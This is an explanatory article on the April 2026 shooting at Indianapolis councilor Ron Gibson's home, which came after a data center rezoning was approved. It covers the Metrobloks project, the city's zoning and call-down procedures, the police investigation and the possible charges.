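# The April 2026 shooting at Indianapolis councilor Ron Gibson's home

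## The event in outline and how Indianapolis approves a data center

In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired about 13 shots into the front door of Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis, Indiana, and left a note on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers". Gibson sits on the City-County Council, the 25-member elected legislature of Indianapolis and surrounding Marion County. He and his eight-year-old son were at home, but neither was hurt. Mirror Indy (2026), a local nonprofit newsroom, reported that the Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department (IMPD) called the shooting isolated and targeted and opened an investigation with help from the FBI. Police had not identified a suspect when CBS News covered the case, and by early December 2026 no arrest had been reported.

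Five days before the shooting, the Metropolitan Development Commission, an appointed body that rules on land-use requests in Indianapolis, approved the Metrobloks project, a $500 million data center in Gibson's district. Gibson had publicly supported the project but did not vote on it, because he is not a member of the commission. Many news reports wrongly said he had voted for it, including the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at after voting in favor* (2026). He had the power to pull the project out of the council's routine business and ask for a separate hearing and vote, but he had told Mirror Indy (2026) that he did not intend to use it.

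### Ron Gibson

Gibson is a Democrat who represents District 8, on the northeast side of Indianapolis. The Washington Examiner reported that he was in his third term, while WRTV's *‘No Data Centers’* reported that he had served since 2023. The Examiner is right, with a qualification.

Gibson first served on the council from 2000 to 2007, according to *Meet the candidate for City-County Council District 8* (2023), a profile by WFYI, the city's public radio station. A membership list in the journal of the Indianapolis City-County Council names him as one of four at-large members, who represented the whole county rather than a district, and the minutes of the Indianapolis City-County Council (2003) show that he answered the roll call on 3 February 2003. After those two four-year terms, he spent 16 years off the council. He won the District 8 election in November 2023 and took the seat on 1 January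 2024, beginning his third term on the council and his first for District 8.

During the long gap, Gibson worked as a consultant and ran for the Democratic nomination for mayor. He asked readers for their vote in an Indianapolis Business Journal column, *A multi-part plan to address wide swathe of issues*. By October 2023 he was 57 and a program manager at the health insurer Elevance Health.

Ballotpedia's *Ron Gibson* page shows that he beat Danita Hoskin by 1,726 votes to 1,361 in the Democratic primary for his present seat and had no opponent in November, so about 3,000 primary voters in effect chose the district's councilor. His term ends on 1 January 2028, and council seats are up for election in 2027. Data centers are already driving campaigns against sitting councilors, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors*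 (2026).

Data centers did not come up in the questionnaire that Gibson filled in for WFYI and the Indianapolis Recorder in 2023, but two of his answers bear on the later dispute. Asked about environmental concerns in the district, he promised to seek the community's input "first and foremost". He also wanted any business that receives a tax break to pay at least $20 an hour and to provide child care and training support.

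### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data. Websites, email and company records have relied on data centers for decades. AI has raised demand for them because developers need specialized chips to run the enormous number of calculations that train a model, and then more chips to answer users' requests. The chips use a lot of electricity and give off heat, which many operators remove with water. CBS News found two resulting complaints in towns across the United States, that data centers push up residents' power bills and that they use too much water.

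The largest data centers, called hyperscale data centers, are campuses that developers usually build for a major technology company. Google and Meta have secured very large developments in Indiana, according to WFYI's *As developers make their case, Decatur Township residents still stand opposed* (2025). The online industry tracker Data Center Map estimated in late 2025 that the state had more than 70 data centers. WFYI attributes the state's appeal to plentiful land and generous tax abatements, which reduce a developer's property tax for a set number of years.

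### From petition to commission

Every parcel of land in Indianapolis belongs to a zoning district, and the city's ordinance lists what an owner may build in each. When the commission voted on the Metrobloks project in April 2026, the ordinance had no district for data centers, and much of the argument turned on that gap, as Indiana Public Media's *Controversial data center is approved for Indianapolis neighborhood* (2026) reported. (Councilors voted in July to advance a moratorium, a temporary stop on approving new ones, according to Mirror Indy.)

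A developer whose project does not fit the existing zoning can ask for a rezoning or a variance of use, and the choice determines whether elected officials get a vote. A rezoning changes the uses the law allows on the land, while a variance of use leaves the zoning as it is and permits one use that the zoning does not allow.

The most detailed plain-language guide to the procedure comes from the civic council of Decatur Township, on the southwest side of the county. The chair of the council's land-use committee has publicly criticized how one data center developer used the rules, so the council is not neutral, but its description of the steps agrees almost entirely with a guide by Mirror Indy (2026).

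A rezoning starts when the developer files a petition with the city's planning staff, who draw up a legal notice and a list of the people who must receive it. The list covers councilors, neighborhood organizations that have registered an interest in the area, and owners of property within two parcels of the site or within about 600 feet, whichever is less. (Mirror Indy gives the distance as 660 feet.) On a street of small lots, two parcels is only a few houses, so many people who live close to a proposed data center will get no letter.

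The developer is customarily expected, but not legally required, to meet community groups before the hearing. The developer gets one automatic postponement, and everyone else shares one. Any further delay needs a reason that the official in charge accepts. Meanwhile, a city planner reviews the petition, residents' letters and documents from utilities, then makes a recommendation.

The first hearing is before the hearing examiner, a lawyer who works for the city under contract. In early 2026 this was Judy Weerts Hall. If nobody objects to a petition, the examiner approves it after a very brief hearing. Otherwise, the developer gets 15 minutes and the opponents, whom Indianapolis calls remonstrators, share another 15. A councilor speaking for either side has no time limit. After the planner's summary and five minutes of rebuttal for each side, the examiner announces a decision and gives her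 reasons, though formally the decision is only a recommendation to the commission.

The recommendation still matters because the commission adopts it unless the losing side appeals within five business days. If there is an appeal, the commission's nine unpaid, appointed members hear the case again under the same time limits and vote by paper ballot.

State law forbids anyone to contact the hearing examiner or a commissioner about a pending petition. Residents can instead write to the planner on the case, who puts the letter in the file, or speak at the hearing, where opponents share 15 minutes. They can lobby councilors directly, and Mirror Indy advises them to write to their own councilor or to all of them.

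A developer that wants a tax incentive applies separately to Indianapolis Economic Development Inc., the nonprofit that handles business development for the city. The commission votes on the incentive, sometimes at the same meeting as the land-use request. The council votes only if the site is in a tax increment financing district, an area with special property-tax rules meant to attract development. The Metrobloks site is not in one, so the council has no vote on its tax abatement.

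### The council and the call-down

The commission's approval does not complete a rezoning, because a rezoning changes the zoning map, which has the force of law, and only the council can pass laws. Under the commission's rules, the petition also cannot go to the council until the developer has filed any written commitments that the commission required or allowed (reprinted in Indianapolis Department of Metropolitan Development, 2025).

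The council then normally passes all the commission's rezonings in one batch, without separate votes. Indiana Public Media could therefore report, based on the commission's vote alone, that the Metrobloks project was very likely to go ahead.

In a call-down, the councilor for the district asks the council to take one petition out of the batch. If a majority of the councilors present agree, the two sides meet to look for a compromise. If they find none, the council holds its own public hearing at a later meeting and votes on that project alone. Fifteen councilors must vote against the project to block it.

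That threshold favors the developer. Fifteen is three fifths of the council's 25 seats, and only votes against the project count toward it, so an abstention or absence helps the developer as much as a yes vote. If the council voted 14 to 11 against a data center, the project would still be approved.

Both procedural guides and Indiana Public Media attribute the power to start a call-down to the councilor for the district. The other 24 councilors can support a call-down or vote it down, but they cannot start one for land outside their own districts. News coverage has been imprecise about this. WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood data center advances despite months of resident pushback* (2026), for instance, refers to councilors in general calling a project down.

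Opponents of data centers remember Google's project in Franklin Township, on the southeast side. Deep Meadow Ventures brought the petition, the hearing examiner favored it, and the commission took it up on 20 August 2025. Councilor Michael-Paul Hart then called it down for council review, which gave neighbors who had lost before the examiner another chance to oppose it. The project failed that September, and WFYI attributes the failure to the council's oversight.

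### How a variance of use avoids the council

None of this applies to a variance of use. A variance does not change the zoning map, so the law does not treat it as legislation and it never goes to the council. Most variance requests go to one of three boards of zoning appeals, each with five unpaid members. In a few narrow circumstances, the district councilor or the head of the planning section can appeal a board's decision to the commission, but this rarely happens. When the commission rules on a variance, its decision is final and no councilor can call it down.

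Mirror Indy compares a rezoning to turning a bacon cheeseburger into a bacon chicken sandwich, and a variance to adding mushrooms to the burger. The comparison works well for the small variances the guide mentions, such as permission to exceed a height limit, but less well for a variance of use, which can add an entire industry to a site. The civic council in Decatur Township argues that a substantial enough variance of use amounts to a rezoning, and calls it a loophole.

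The group had a current example in Sabey Data Centers, a Seattle developer that wanted to build on roughly 130 acres in the township, close to homes. Mirror Indy reported that the land was already zoned industrial because of an earlier plan for a technology park. Sabey asked for a variance of use. Its petition went to the hearing examiner and the commission, a path that the civic council's guide describes for some petitions that combine several requests, but the City-County Council had no vote.

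Residents told WFYI that this was a workaround to avoid public scrutiny. Pat Andrews, who chairs the civic council's land-use committee and has worked with the group for three decades, said that developers who cannot face the "most vigorous public process" should perhaps rethink their plans. The township's councilor, Republican Josh Bain, had said in November 2025 that he wanted the community to be heard before any decision. He could speak at the hearings but lacked the power that Hart had used against Google.

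It is hard to see why a data center on 130 acres should avoid a council vote that a far smaller rezoning would need. In the rule's favor, the city had already set this land aside for industry, and voting on every departure from the zoning code would swamp the council with requests about parking and building heights, though that is a reason to exempt only small variances.

The commission approved Sabey's project in March 2026. According to Mirror Indy, it was the city's first hyperscale data center, spanning roughly 18 football fields. About two weeks later, the commission took up the Metrobloks project, on about 14 acres. Metrobloks had filed for a rezoning, so its much smaller project did need the council's approval, and Gibson was the only councilor who could call it down.

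## The Metrobloks proposal for Martindale-Brightwood

Metrobloks chose the site of the Sherman Drive-In, a movie theater near 25th Street and Sherman Drive that closed in the 1980s. Railroad tracks run along the south side, and single-family houses stand across Sherman Drive to the west. The land adjoins Brightwood Plaza, which has one of the area's only grocery stores (Mirror Indy, 2026), and a public library is close by.

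The city's Department of Metropolitan Development (2026), whose planner recommended approval, recorded the site's current use as truck and trailer parking, though supporters of the project tend to call the land vacant. According to the department's report, the city denied a 1995 request for a recycling plant and waste transfer station there, and applicants withdrew plans for truck repair in 2021 and 2022. In WRTV's *Indianapolis rezoning application submitted for controversial Martindale-Brightwood data center*, Cierra Johnson, a lead organizer of the opposition and an officer of the neighborhood group One Voice Martindale Brightwood, suggested an art center, grocery stores or a pharmacy instead.

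### The buildings

The plan includes a power substation and two buildings, one of about 112,640 square feet with 25 backup generators and one of about 55,500 square feet with 11. It is much smaller than the Sabey project in Decatur Township, which WIBC's *Metrobloks’ $500M Data Center Approved for Indy Neighborhood* puts at $4 billion and more than 1 million square feet.

Metrobloks asked the city to rezone the land from light industrial to C-S, a district that allows an unusually wide mix of uses on one site. The request covered a data center, offices and everything the light industrial district already permitted, so the company could build something else if it didn't build the data center. It could also rearrange the site and add buildings later, with a planning administrator's approval.

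The city planner found that the proposal fitted the county's comprehensive plan, which recommends light industry there. The plan's policies support the proposal less clearly, because they describe light industry as unlikely to make noise and don't recommend it where the land would adjoin housing. The planner quoted both passages but did not discuss whether the houses across Sherman Drive counted as adjoining.

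Metrobloks also wanted three exceptions to the rules on dimensions. (These are variances of development standards, not a variance of use, so they did not take the project out of the council's reach.)

- **Height:** 70 feet, where the district allows 38. The planner agreed on condition that the company plant a year-round screen of evergreens.
- **Setback:** no upper limit on the distance between the buildings and the street, where the rules allow at most 65 feet. Mirror Indy reported that the building would stand closer to the road than the city recommends, but the petition asked for permission to build farther back, with a small public park in between.
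- **Parking:** 60 spaces. At the standard rate of one per 1,500 square feet, the two buildings would need about 112.

### Power, water and noise

Published figures for the power load range from 53 to 75 megawatts. Data Center Map's *Metrobloks Indianapolis IND A1* gives 75 on completion, while Young (2026), in *$500m Data Center Approved For Construction Outside Indianapolis*, gives 72. A sales listing, *IND-A Metrobloks Data Center*, gives 53 megawatts of "IT load", with the first 7.2 due by March 2027. IT load covers only the computers, not cooling and other equipment, so the three figures may well describe the same plan. The planner's written analysis contains no megawatt figure, although power was one of the residents' main complaints.

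They worried that the data center would push up their bills. Metrobloks replied in its filings that it would sign long-term contracts with the utility and pay for any upgrades (Gallenberger, 2026, *Rezoning decision on Martindale-Brightwood data center delayed*). According to Mirror Indy (2026), a letter in the petition said that the electricity would come through contracts with AES Indiana and not from the residential grid. But AES is the local utility, so a contract can settle who pays for a new substation but does not give the data center a separate supply. Growing demand could still make power more expensive for everyone.

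The company's answer on water is stronger. It plans closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water to carry heat away from the computers. It expects to fill the loop once, during construction, with about 19,000 gallons for the first building and 47,500 for the second, and says it will not draw on groundwater.

Some websites have nevertheless given a figure of 5 million gallons a day for the project, which is 75 times the amount needed to fill both loops. The number matches a general upper estimate for much larger sites. Axios (2025), using figures from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, reported that hyperscale data centers cooled by evaporation use 1 million to 5 million gallons a day. A fact sheet from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey also gives up to 5 million for "larger data centers", and lists closed loops as one way to use less. So the figure does not describe what Metrobloks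 proposed. The company's figures do leave out the water that power plants use to generate the site's electricity. Axios pointed out that official counts attribute this water to the plants.

Cooling without evaporation also requires loud machinery. A noise study that Metrobloks commissioned in September 2025 found that the chilled-water units and generators would exceed the recommended levels of 55 decibels at residential property lines and 65 at commercial ones unless the company put sound barriers around them. The consultants took these levels from federal guidelines and other Indiana towns because the Indianapolis ordinance sets no decibel limit.

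As conditions of approval, the planner asked for the barriers, for the company to test equipment only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., and for a report on how the operator would measure noise at the property line to show that it complied with the rules. The city's ordinance sets no numeric noise limit, so it is unclear what the report would achieve.

### The money and the jobs

The $500 million covers two phases. Data Center Map estimates the first at $150 million, which would fit with the smaller building going up first. Mirror Indy reported an estimate of $10 million a year in property tax for the city.

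Metrobloks also pledged $2.5 million for affordable housing and infrastructure in the neighborhood, equal to about three months of that tax. At the April hearing, its chief executive, Ernest Popescu, said the infrastructure money could rise to $20 million, depending on the size of the company's tax abatement. The two sides were still negotiating the abatement. Gibson, however, spoke of at least $20 million in additional investment, according to *Metrobloks data center moves forward in Martindale Brightwood after rezoning approval* (Rauworth, 2026).

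If the neighborhood fund grows in return for a larger tax abatement, the public is paying for part of the fund through uncollected tax. That could still be a good deal for Martindale-Brightwood, since ordinary property tax is spread across the whole city and county. But the city cannot count on both the $20 million and the full $10 million a year.

Estimates of permanent jobs are vague. Rauworth wrote of "dozens", while the planner supported the parking exception because running data centers employ so few people. For Metrobloks's larger project in Missouri, the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Metrobloks announces plans for $1.4 billion data center in Liberty* promises 30 jobs across three buildings. As a rough comparison, the same ratio of jobs to dollars would give Indianapolis about 11. The true number could be higher because even a small site needs people around the clock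 and tenants may bring their own staff, but "dozens" looks optimistic. Popescu also counted on construction work, which would be temporary.

Metrobloks had little track record. The Indianapolis Liberation Center (2025), which campaigned against the project, wrote that the company launched in June 2024 with $5.2 million in seed money and had not yet built a data center. It contrasted this with a WRTV report on a public meeting on 23 September 2025, which said the company already had centers in six metropolitan areas. The Liberation Center is a partisan source, but the difference it identified between announced and operating sites matters when a developer makes long-term promises.

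### Lead in the soil

Martindale-Brightwood is a historically Black neighborhood that railroads and heavy industry shaped for decades. EPA's *American Lead Site* places one of the plants, American Lead, in the neighborhood. According to IDEM, the state's environmental agency, NL Industries ran a secondary smelter there between 1946 and 1965 to recover lead from scrap. Lead from the smelter contaminated the surface soil of the surrounding community.

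The cleanup took decades and is incomplete. NL Industries removed soil from 224 properties between 2005 and 2007. Starting in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed more than 25,000 tons from another 103, then returned in 2024 for 48 more. In the first round, according to EPA, crews dug out soil with at least 400 milligrams of lead per kilogram, but went no deeper than one foot in most of a yard and two feet in gardens and play areas. They marked any contaminated soil left underneath with orange snow fencing. IDEM advises people in the affected area to check a property's status before digging, and has no money for further removals.

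A large construction project was therefore bound to raise questions about soil. Johnson told the hearing examiner in February that the site had been empty so long "because it's full of environmental pollutants". Tyler Ochs, the lawyer for Metrobloks, replied that a phase one assessment in September 2025 had found no recognized environmental conditions. He also promised continuous soil testing during construction, according to WRTV's *Hearing examiner recommends approval for Metrobloks data center despite community pushback* (2026). A phase one assessment normally involves a site visit and a records search but no soil samples, so it is weak evidence of whether the soil is contaminated. Popescu himself called the land a "brownfield", a term for property that is harder to reuse because of known or suspected contamination.

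Opponents had put contamination reports into the file. Planning staff reviewed them again after the February hearing and decided that they concerned only a separate parcel at the site's northwest corner, outside the rezoning. The packet for the April hearing (Metropolitan Development Commission, 2026) records this finding and also lists an abutting parcel to the north as part of the site plan but not the rezoning. The descriptions suggest that these are the same parcel. If so, staff were right about the legal boundary but did not address the concern about where the company would dig.

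### From the filing to the hearing examiner

At the September 2025 meeting, Metrobloks said it would spend the next few months gathering residents' views before filing a proposal. It filed about three weeks later, on 16 October, and also pulled out of a second public meeting set for 21 October. According to the Liberation Center, an environmental advocate told Mirror Indy that the company had chosen to meet privately with selected community leaders instead.

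By then residents were protesting. Mirror Indy counted nearly 100 people at one demonstration, and protesters briefly stopped traffic days before the filing. The Indianapolis Recorder reported that state senator Andrea Hunley, a Democrat, spoke at a rally alongside church and neighborhood leaders.

Gibson backed the project from the start. He told WRTV that autumn that it "gives new life to a site that has sat vacant for far too long". In January he argued that it differed from the larger data centers planned elsewhere in the region. "We cannot put all data centers in the same box," he said at a councilors' forum, adding that some were bad for the community and some might be good investments. Ochs made a similar case, describing Metrobloks as a small business that would lease space to tenants such as hospitals, banks and schools for email, cloud storage or AI. However, Missouri's announcement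 describes the company as focused on "AI-ready" infrastructure.

Neighborhood groups used the rules on delays to postpone the first hearing from December to January and then to 12 February. Half an hour before the hearing, six councilors issued a joint statement supporting the neighborhood and asking Metrobloks to pause or withdraw until the city had clear rules for data centers. WFYI named them as Vop Osili, Rena Allen, Dan Boots, Keith Graves, Carlos Perkins and Leroy Robinson. Jesse Brown, who represents District 13, also opposed the project, which brought the number of known critics to seven on a council where blocking it would take fifteen votes. Mayor Joe Hogsett's office declined to intervene, and a spokesperson said earlier mayors had also stayed out of rezonings.

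At the hearing, Brown argued that it was too easy to compare a handsome picture of a new building with a derelict lot. He said the real question was whether the city wanted a large industrial building there that was not designed for the public or for many workers. Gibson said that residents had raised valid concerns and that he would not support the request if he thought it imposed "new or unreasonable burdens" on nearby homes or businesses. In a letter to the commission, he called the project "a rare and significant opportunity".

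The examiner recommended approval. WRTV reported that she cited the closed-loop cooling and the plans for a substation. Denell Howard, a community leader, called the decision insulting but said it would also motivate people. He told WFYI that he had yet to meet a resident who favored the data center. The file that the Metropolitan Development Commission (2026) published for its April hearing includes papers in support as well as objections, so opposition was not quite unanimous among participants, though there is little sign that residents organized in support.

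Opponents appealed and filed a motion to dismiss the petition. The commission was due to hear the case on 4 March but postponed it until 1 April at the request of Gibson, the district's councilor.

### The vote on 1 April

Dozens of people gathered outside the City-County Building before the hearing. Some carried signs that read "Data centers are the new redlining", a reference to the practice of denying loans and investment to Black neighborhoods. The hearing lasted about two hours.

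Josh Riddick, an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, focused on the missing zoning rules. If the city would allow a project of this size near a grocery store, a library and homes, he said, "a data center can go anywhere". His argument did not depend on how much water or power this building would use, so the company could not answer it with engineering promises. Residents also said the project conflicted with their quality-of-life plan, a set of neighborhood goals for 2025 to 2030. Johnson dismissed the $2.5 million as "pennies in exchange for our health and well being".

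The objections were about land, health and money. Residents quoted in the coverage hardly mentioned AI, though reporters routinely explained that it was driving demand for data centers.

Ochs told the commission that the project would expand the tax base and that Metrobloks would pay its own utility and infrastructure costs, Indiana Public Media reported. Gibson also spoke in favor. Members asked questions, then approved the petition 6 to 2 without explaining their votes. Afterwards, a Mirror Indy photograph shows Gibson smiling as audience members shouted at him. State representative Gregory Porter, a Democrat who had spoken for the residents, called the decision "a slap in the face". He said residents had contacted their officials, protested and spoken with one voice, and that the city had ignored them.

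Gibson did not vote that day. The commission's packet lists all nine members, five appointed by the mayor and four by the council, and he is not among them. *A councilmember backed a data center project* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune the day after the shooting, reported this correctly. *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026), published by Broadband Breakfast the same day, counted him among the city leaders who "voted 6-2". The error, which also appears in the Washington Examiner's headline, makes Gibson look like one of the people who decided the case rather than the project's most prominent local supporter.

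In the statement ruling out a call-down, Gibson argued that the project had met the city's land-use standards and that the commission should treat every petition consistently. He promised to work to make the company's commitments "meaningful, enforceable" and directly beneficial to residents.

Gibson's decision to forgo a call-down, and the compromise talks that come with it, reduced his leverage over the commitments he promised to enforce, though it is fair to argue that one developer should not face a special hurdle because its project is unpopular. The decision also meant that residents would get no hearing before the council, which approved the rezoning on 4 May. Protect Martindale Brightwood, a coalition formed to fight the project, said after the commission's vote that it was considering legal action. Johnson told reporters that opponents would prefer the company to "pack up their things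 and go home" but were still open to reworking the plan with it.

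## The shooting of 6 April 2026 and the police investigation

Most of what the public knows about the night of the shooting comes from Gibson, because no one who saw the shooter has given a published account and police did not reach the house until about eight hours after the shooting.

### The night and the morning after

In a written statement published in full by WRTV, Gibson said the shots came between about 12:45 and 12:50 a.m., less than an hour after Easter Sunday ended. He said he ran to his son to reassure him that he was safe. The police account begins with a call just after 9 a.m., according to WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026). The police account mentions no earlier call from a neighbor, so the time of the shooting comes only from Gibson's statement.

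Gibson explained the delay by telling FOX59 that he woke at the time but did not notice the bullet holes until morning, according to Nightingale's *Indianapolis city councilor’s home shot up days after backing controversial data center*. Indy Politics, a local news site, wrote that IMPD "responded immediately", which can only be true of the response to the morning call. The delay probably made the case harder to investigate, because police could not stop a car leaving the area or secure the doorstep that night, and any neighbor who heard the shots would have had to recall them the next day.

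The damage to the front door is the best-supported detail of the night. WIBC's *Councilor Ron Gibson's Indy Home Targeted in Shooting* reported that officers found several bullet holes in the door and a shattered glass storm door in front of it. An evidence technician took photographs and collected evidence. Gibson also photographed the damage, and The Washington Times (2026) printed an image of the door supplied by the council's communications office. An Indianapolis Star photographer was outside while investigators worked. Fox News's *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (Dorgan, 2026) ran that photographer's picture along with one of investigators examining the holes.

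It is less clear how far the bullets went. Gibson said they struck "just steps" from the dining room table where his son had been playing with Legos the day before. Broadband Breakfast wrote that they broke through the door and into the dining room, which goes further than his statement. In late May, WRTV described repairs to the "doors and walls" of the house, which suggest damage beyond the front door but don't establish whether any bullet reached the dining room.

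Gibson's photograph shows a handwritten note that reads "NO DATA CENTERS" in capitals. The police statements quoted in the news describe the gunfire but not the note, so the public evidence for it is his account and his photograph. Officials accepted both immediately, and the council's president, Maggie Lewis, referred the same day to "a threatening message left behind".

### Where the accounts differ

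Gibson put the number of shots at 13 in his written statement. That evening he gave reporters higher figures. Indy Politics reported 13 to 15, and WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* reported at least 15. He didn't recognize the noise as gunfire at the time, so the figure more likely comes from bullet holes or spent casings that he or the officers counted in daylight than from counting the shots as he heard them. News coverage contains no separate police count. "About 13" is a reasonable estimate because 13 is the number in his only written account.

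Some of the confusion comes from treating rounds fired and bullet holes as the same thing. Angelo wrote in Fortune that Gibson woke just before 1 a.m. to find 13 bullet holes. That puts the discovery about eight hours too early and counts shots as holes, although a bullet can miss or shatter a pane of glass without leaving a hole.

Reports also differ on what woke Gibson. In his statement, Gibson said that gunfire woke him and his son. That evening he described the sound of breaking glass, and said he didn't realize until morning that bullets had broken the storm door, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*. The two versions are reasonably consistent, because the shots and the breaking glass would have come at almost the same time, and he knew what he had heard by the time he issued the statement on Monday afternoon.

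The accounts of Gibson's son are harder to reconcile. According to the statement, the boy woke up and his father ran to him. Indy Politics reported that he was asleep when the shots came and, in Gibson's words, "unaware of any of the events". These could both be true if the boy woke without learning that the noise was gunfire. WIBC reported that the noise woke father and son, and that Gibson then shielded the boy from what had happened and kept him out of certain rooms.

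Gibson's statement places the note on the doorstep. The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member’s home* places it under the doormat, as do Dorgan and a caption to Gibson's photograph in the Washington Examiner's *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* (2026). CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* describes a zip-closed bag on the doorstep, and The Washington Times describes a plastic bag by the front door. These accounts would all be consistent with a sheet of paper in a bag, tucked under a mat on the doorstep.

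The bag is the most useful of these details because it suggests that someone wrote the note before arriving and wanted it to survive the weather. The message was therefore probably part of the plan.

### The first responses

The council held its monthly meeting that evening with extra security. The Metrobloks rezoning was not on the agenda. Gibson attended and told reporters that he had been right to support the data center, which he said would move the site "from blight to opportunity". He said people were free to disagree with him but never to threaten violence. He said of whoever had fired at his house, "My faith calls me to forgive," and added that he "would just ask why."

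Lewis told him at the meeting that she was sorry and that his colleagues stood with him. In a written statement, she called the shooting an "alarming and unacceptable escalation" and an act of intimidation, and urged anyone with information to cooperate with police. Mayor Joe Hogsett said the city was putting all available resources into finding those responsible.

The council's minority Republicans said they were "outraged and disturbed", the Indianapolis Recorder reported. Their leader, Brian Mowery, told Indy Politics that "this isn't the Wild West" and that frustrated residents should use the ballot box. He treated the motive as known, speaking of someone shooting up a house because they "didn't like what they did". The police union, the Fraternal Order of Police, called the shooting a "brazen violent attack" and urged lawmakers to act, according to Indy Daily Brief's *Spike in shootings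 and downtown violence*. This is an automated digest of local news, so it is a weaker source than the others. It also reported that neighbors were on edge and installing cameras.

Metrobloks said it was "shocked and deeply saddened" and that debate over public projects had to stay within the law, ABC News reported in *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home* (Sarnoff, 2026). The company did not mention its own project in the quoted passages.

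Protect Martindale Brightwood, the coalition fighting the data center, condemned the violence the same day and said that "any signage or messaging at the scene" had no connection with the organization. It also restated its case against Metrobloks, citing community voice, environmental impact and neighborhood stability, and said it would pursue these concerns through dialogue and lawful action. "We will not allow violence to define this movement," the group said in a statement published by Mirror Indy (2026).

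No police statement in the coverage links the group to the shooting. The group's denial covers only what it wrote or approved itself. It could not answer for everyone who opposed the project, since opposition had come from across the city. It would be unfair for its opponents to blame the group for a stranger's note, and the statements from Lewis, Hogsett and Metrobloks did not do so.

### Who is investigating

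IMPD's North District Violent Crimes Task Force is investigating the shooting. An FBI spokesperson told ABC News that IMPD is the lead agency. The FBI's involvement doesn't mean that federal prosecutors have taken over or that investigators have classed the shooting as terrorism, since local police often ask the FBI for help when they want more people or laboratory capacity.

Gibson also thanked "Homeland Security" in his statement but did not say whether he meant the federal department or Indiana's state agency of the same name. Indy Politics reported that the Department of Homeland Security was at the scene, and Dorgan cited a FOX59 report that it was assisting. The IMPD statements quoted in the press name only the FBI, so any role for Homeland Security is less well established than the FBI's.

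IMPD called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident". The department did not explain the phrase in the coverage, but police commonly use "targeted" when they think an attacker chose a particular person or address. "Isolated" usually means they see no link to a series of crimes and no continuing danger to the public.

IMPD described the shooting as isolated and targeted on the first day, before it had identified a suspect, so later evidence could change that judgment. The description was reasonable given the cluster of bullet holes in a single front door. Axios reported that this was the first time opposition to data centers in Marion County had turned violent, which also fits the idea of an isolated event. "Isolated" does not imply that one person acted alone, because a group can carry out an isolated attack. A targeted attack can also have any motive, and IMPD did not announce one.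 The description offered other councilors limited reassurance, because someone who had picked out one official over a policy could pick out another.

The physical evidence could still be valuable. Paper and plastic can hold fingerprints or DNA, and examiners could compare the handwriting with a suspect's, although three words in capitals give them little to work with. If officers recovered casings, investigators could use the federal database of ballistic images to connect the gun to other shootings. The coverage does not specify what the technician collected or whether any laboratory has produced a result.

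Little information about the investigation is public. On 7 April, IMPD did not immediately answer Fortune's request for an update, and The Washington Times reported that police had made no arrests. According to the Associated Press article *Indianapolis councilman says someone fired shots at his home*, the details of the incident were not yet clear. Police asked people with information to contact them or Crime Stoppers of Central Indiana, a tip line.

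In its account of the 4 May council meeting, which Mirror Indy republished, WFYI reported that no one had been arrested. This is the latest report to address arrests directly. At the end of May, *Proposal would remove councilors’ home addresses from ethics forms after shooting* (Anderson, 2026) and WRTV's story on the same proposal both recalled the attack without mentioning a suspect. The lack of later news of an arrest or charge is weaker evidence than a police statement, and investigators may know more than they have made public.

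### Which offenses could apply

Prosecutors have had nobody to charge because no suspect is in custody. The closest match in the Indiana Code is criminal recklessness (section 35-42-2-2), which is recklessly, knowingly or intentionally doing something that creates a substantial risk of bodily injury to someone else. The basic offense is a misdemeanor, but firing a gun into an inhabited dwelling makes it a Level 5 felony, which carries one to six years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the shooter meant to hit anyone or that the shooting was related to data centers.

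Attempted murder is a far more serious charge, a Level 1 felony with a range of 20 to 40 years. It would also be harder to prove, because Indiana's courts require proof that the attacker specifically intended to kill. Jurors may infer that intent when someone uses a deadly weapon in a way likely to cause death, and 13 rounds fired at the door of an occupied house could have killed someone. But shots at a closed front door after midnight, when most people are in bed, are also consistent with trying to frighten someone. The note arguably helps the defense, because it makes most sense if whoever left it expected Gibson to read it.

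The note matters most for the offense of intimidation, in section 35-45-2-1. This covers threats made with certain aims, such as forcing a person to act against their will or making them fear retaliation for a past lawful act. The statute defines a threat as an expression, "by words or action", of an intention to do certain kinds of harm, including unlawfully injuring someone or damaging property.

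"No Data Centers" is a political slogan that anyone may put on a sign. On its own it is not a threat, and it makes no demand of Gibson by name. A prosecutor would argue that the gunfire was the threat and that the shooter used the message to explain it. Intimidation is a Level 5 felony if the person uses a deadly weapon while committing it.

Gibson had lawfully spoken in favor of the project and still had the power to call it down in the following weeks, so the shooter might have wanted to punish him for the speech or to change his mind about the call-down. To prove intimidation, a prosecutor would have to show that the shooter had an aim the statute covers, which isn't required for criminal recklessness.

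The damage to the door could also support a charge of criminal mischief, which is a misdemeanor unless the loss reaches $50,000 or another special circumstance applies. Prosecutors in Indiana generally have five years to charge a Level 5 felony, which in this case means until April 2031, and have no deadline for a Level 1 felony.

### What the note can show about motive

The note is good evidence that whoever left it wanted Gibson to connect the shooting with data centers. The timing makes the Metrobloks project the obvious subject. Five days earlier, the crowd at the commission's hearing had booed Gibson as he spoke in favor of it, and most of the room stood when someone asked those who disapproved to do so, CBS News reported. He then defended the decision on Facebook. Anyone following the dispute, inside or outside the district, could have known that he supported the project.

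The shooter very likely also wrote the note, but this is an inference. Gibson attributed both acts to one person, though he didn't realize until the morning that anyone had fired at the house. Two people could have gone to the house together, or one could have written the note for another. The note and the shots came so soon after the hearing that they are very unlikely to be unrelated, but the note's wording can't establish how many people took part.

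The note's three words also do not show why the writer opposed data centers. The note does not mention Metrobloks, Martindale-Brightwood or AI. Residents had several objections to the project, and people elsewhere in the county had fought other data centers for their own reasons. Someone with any of these complaints could have written the same words, as could someone who mainly objected to technology companies.

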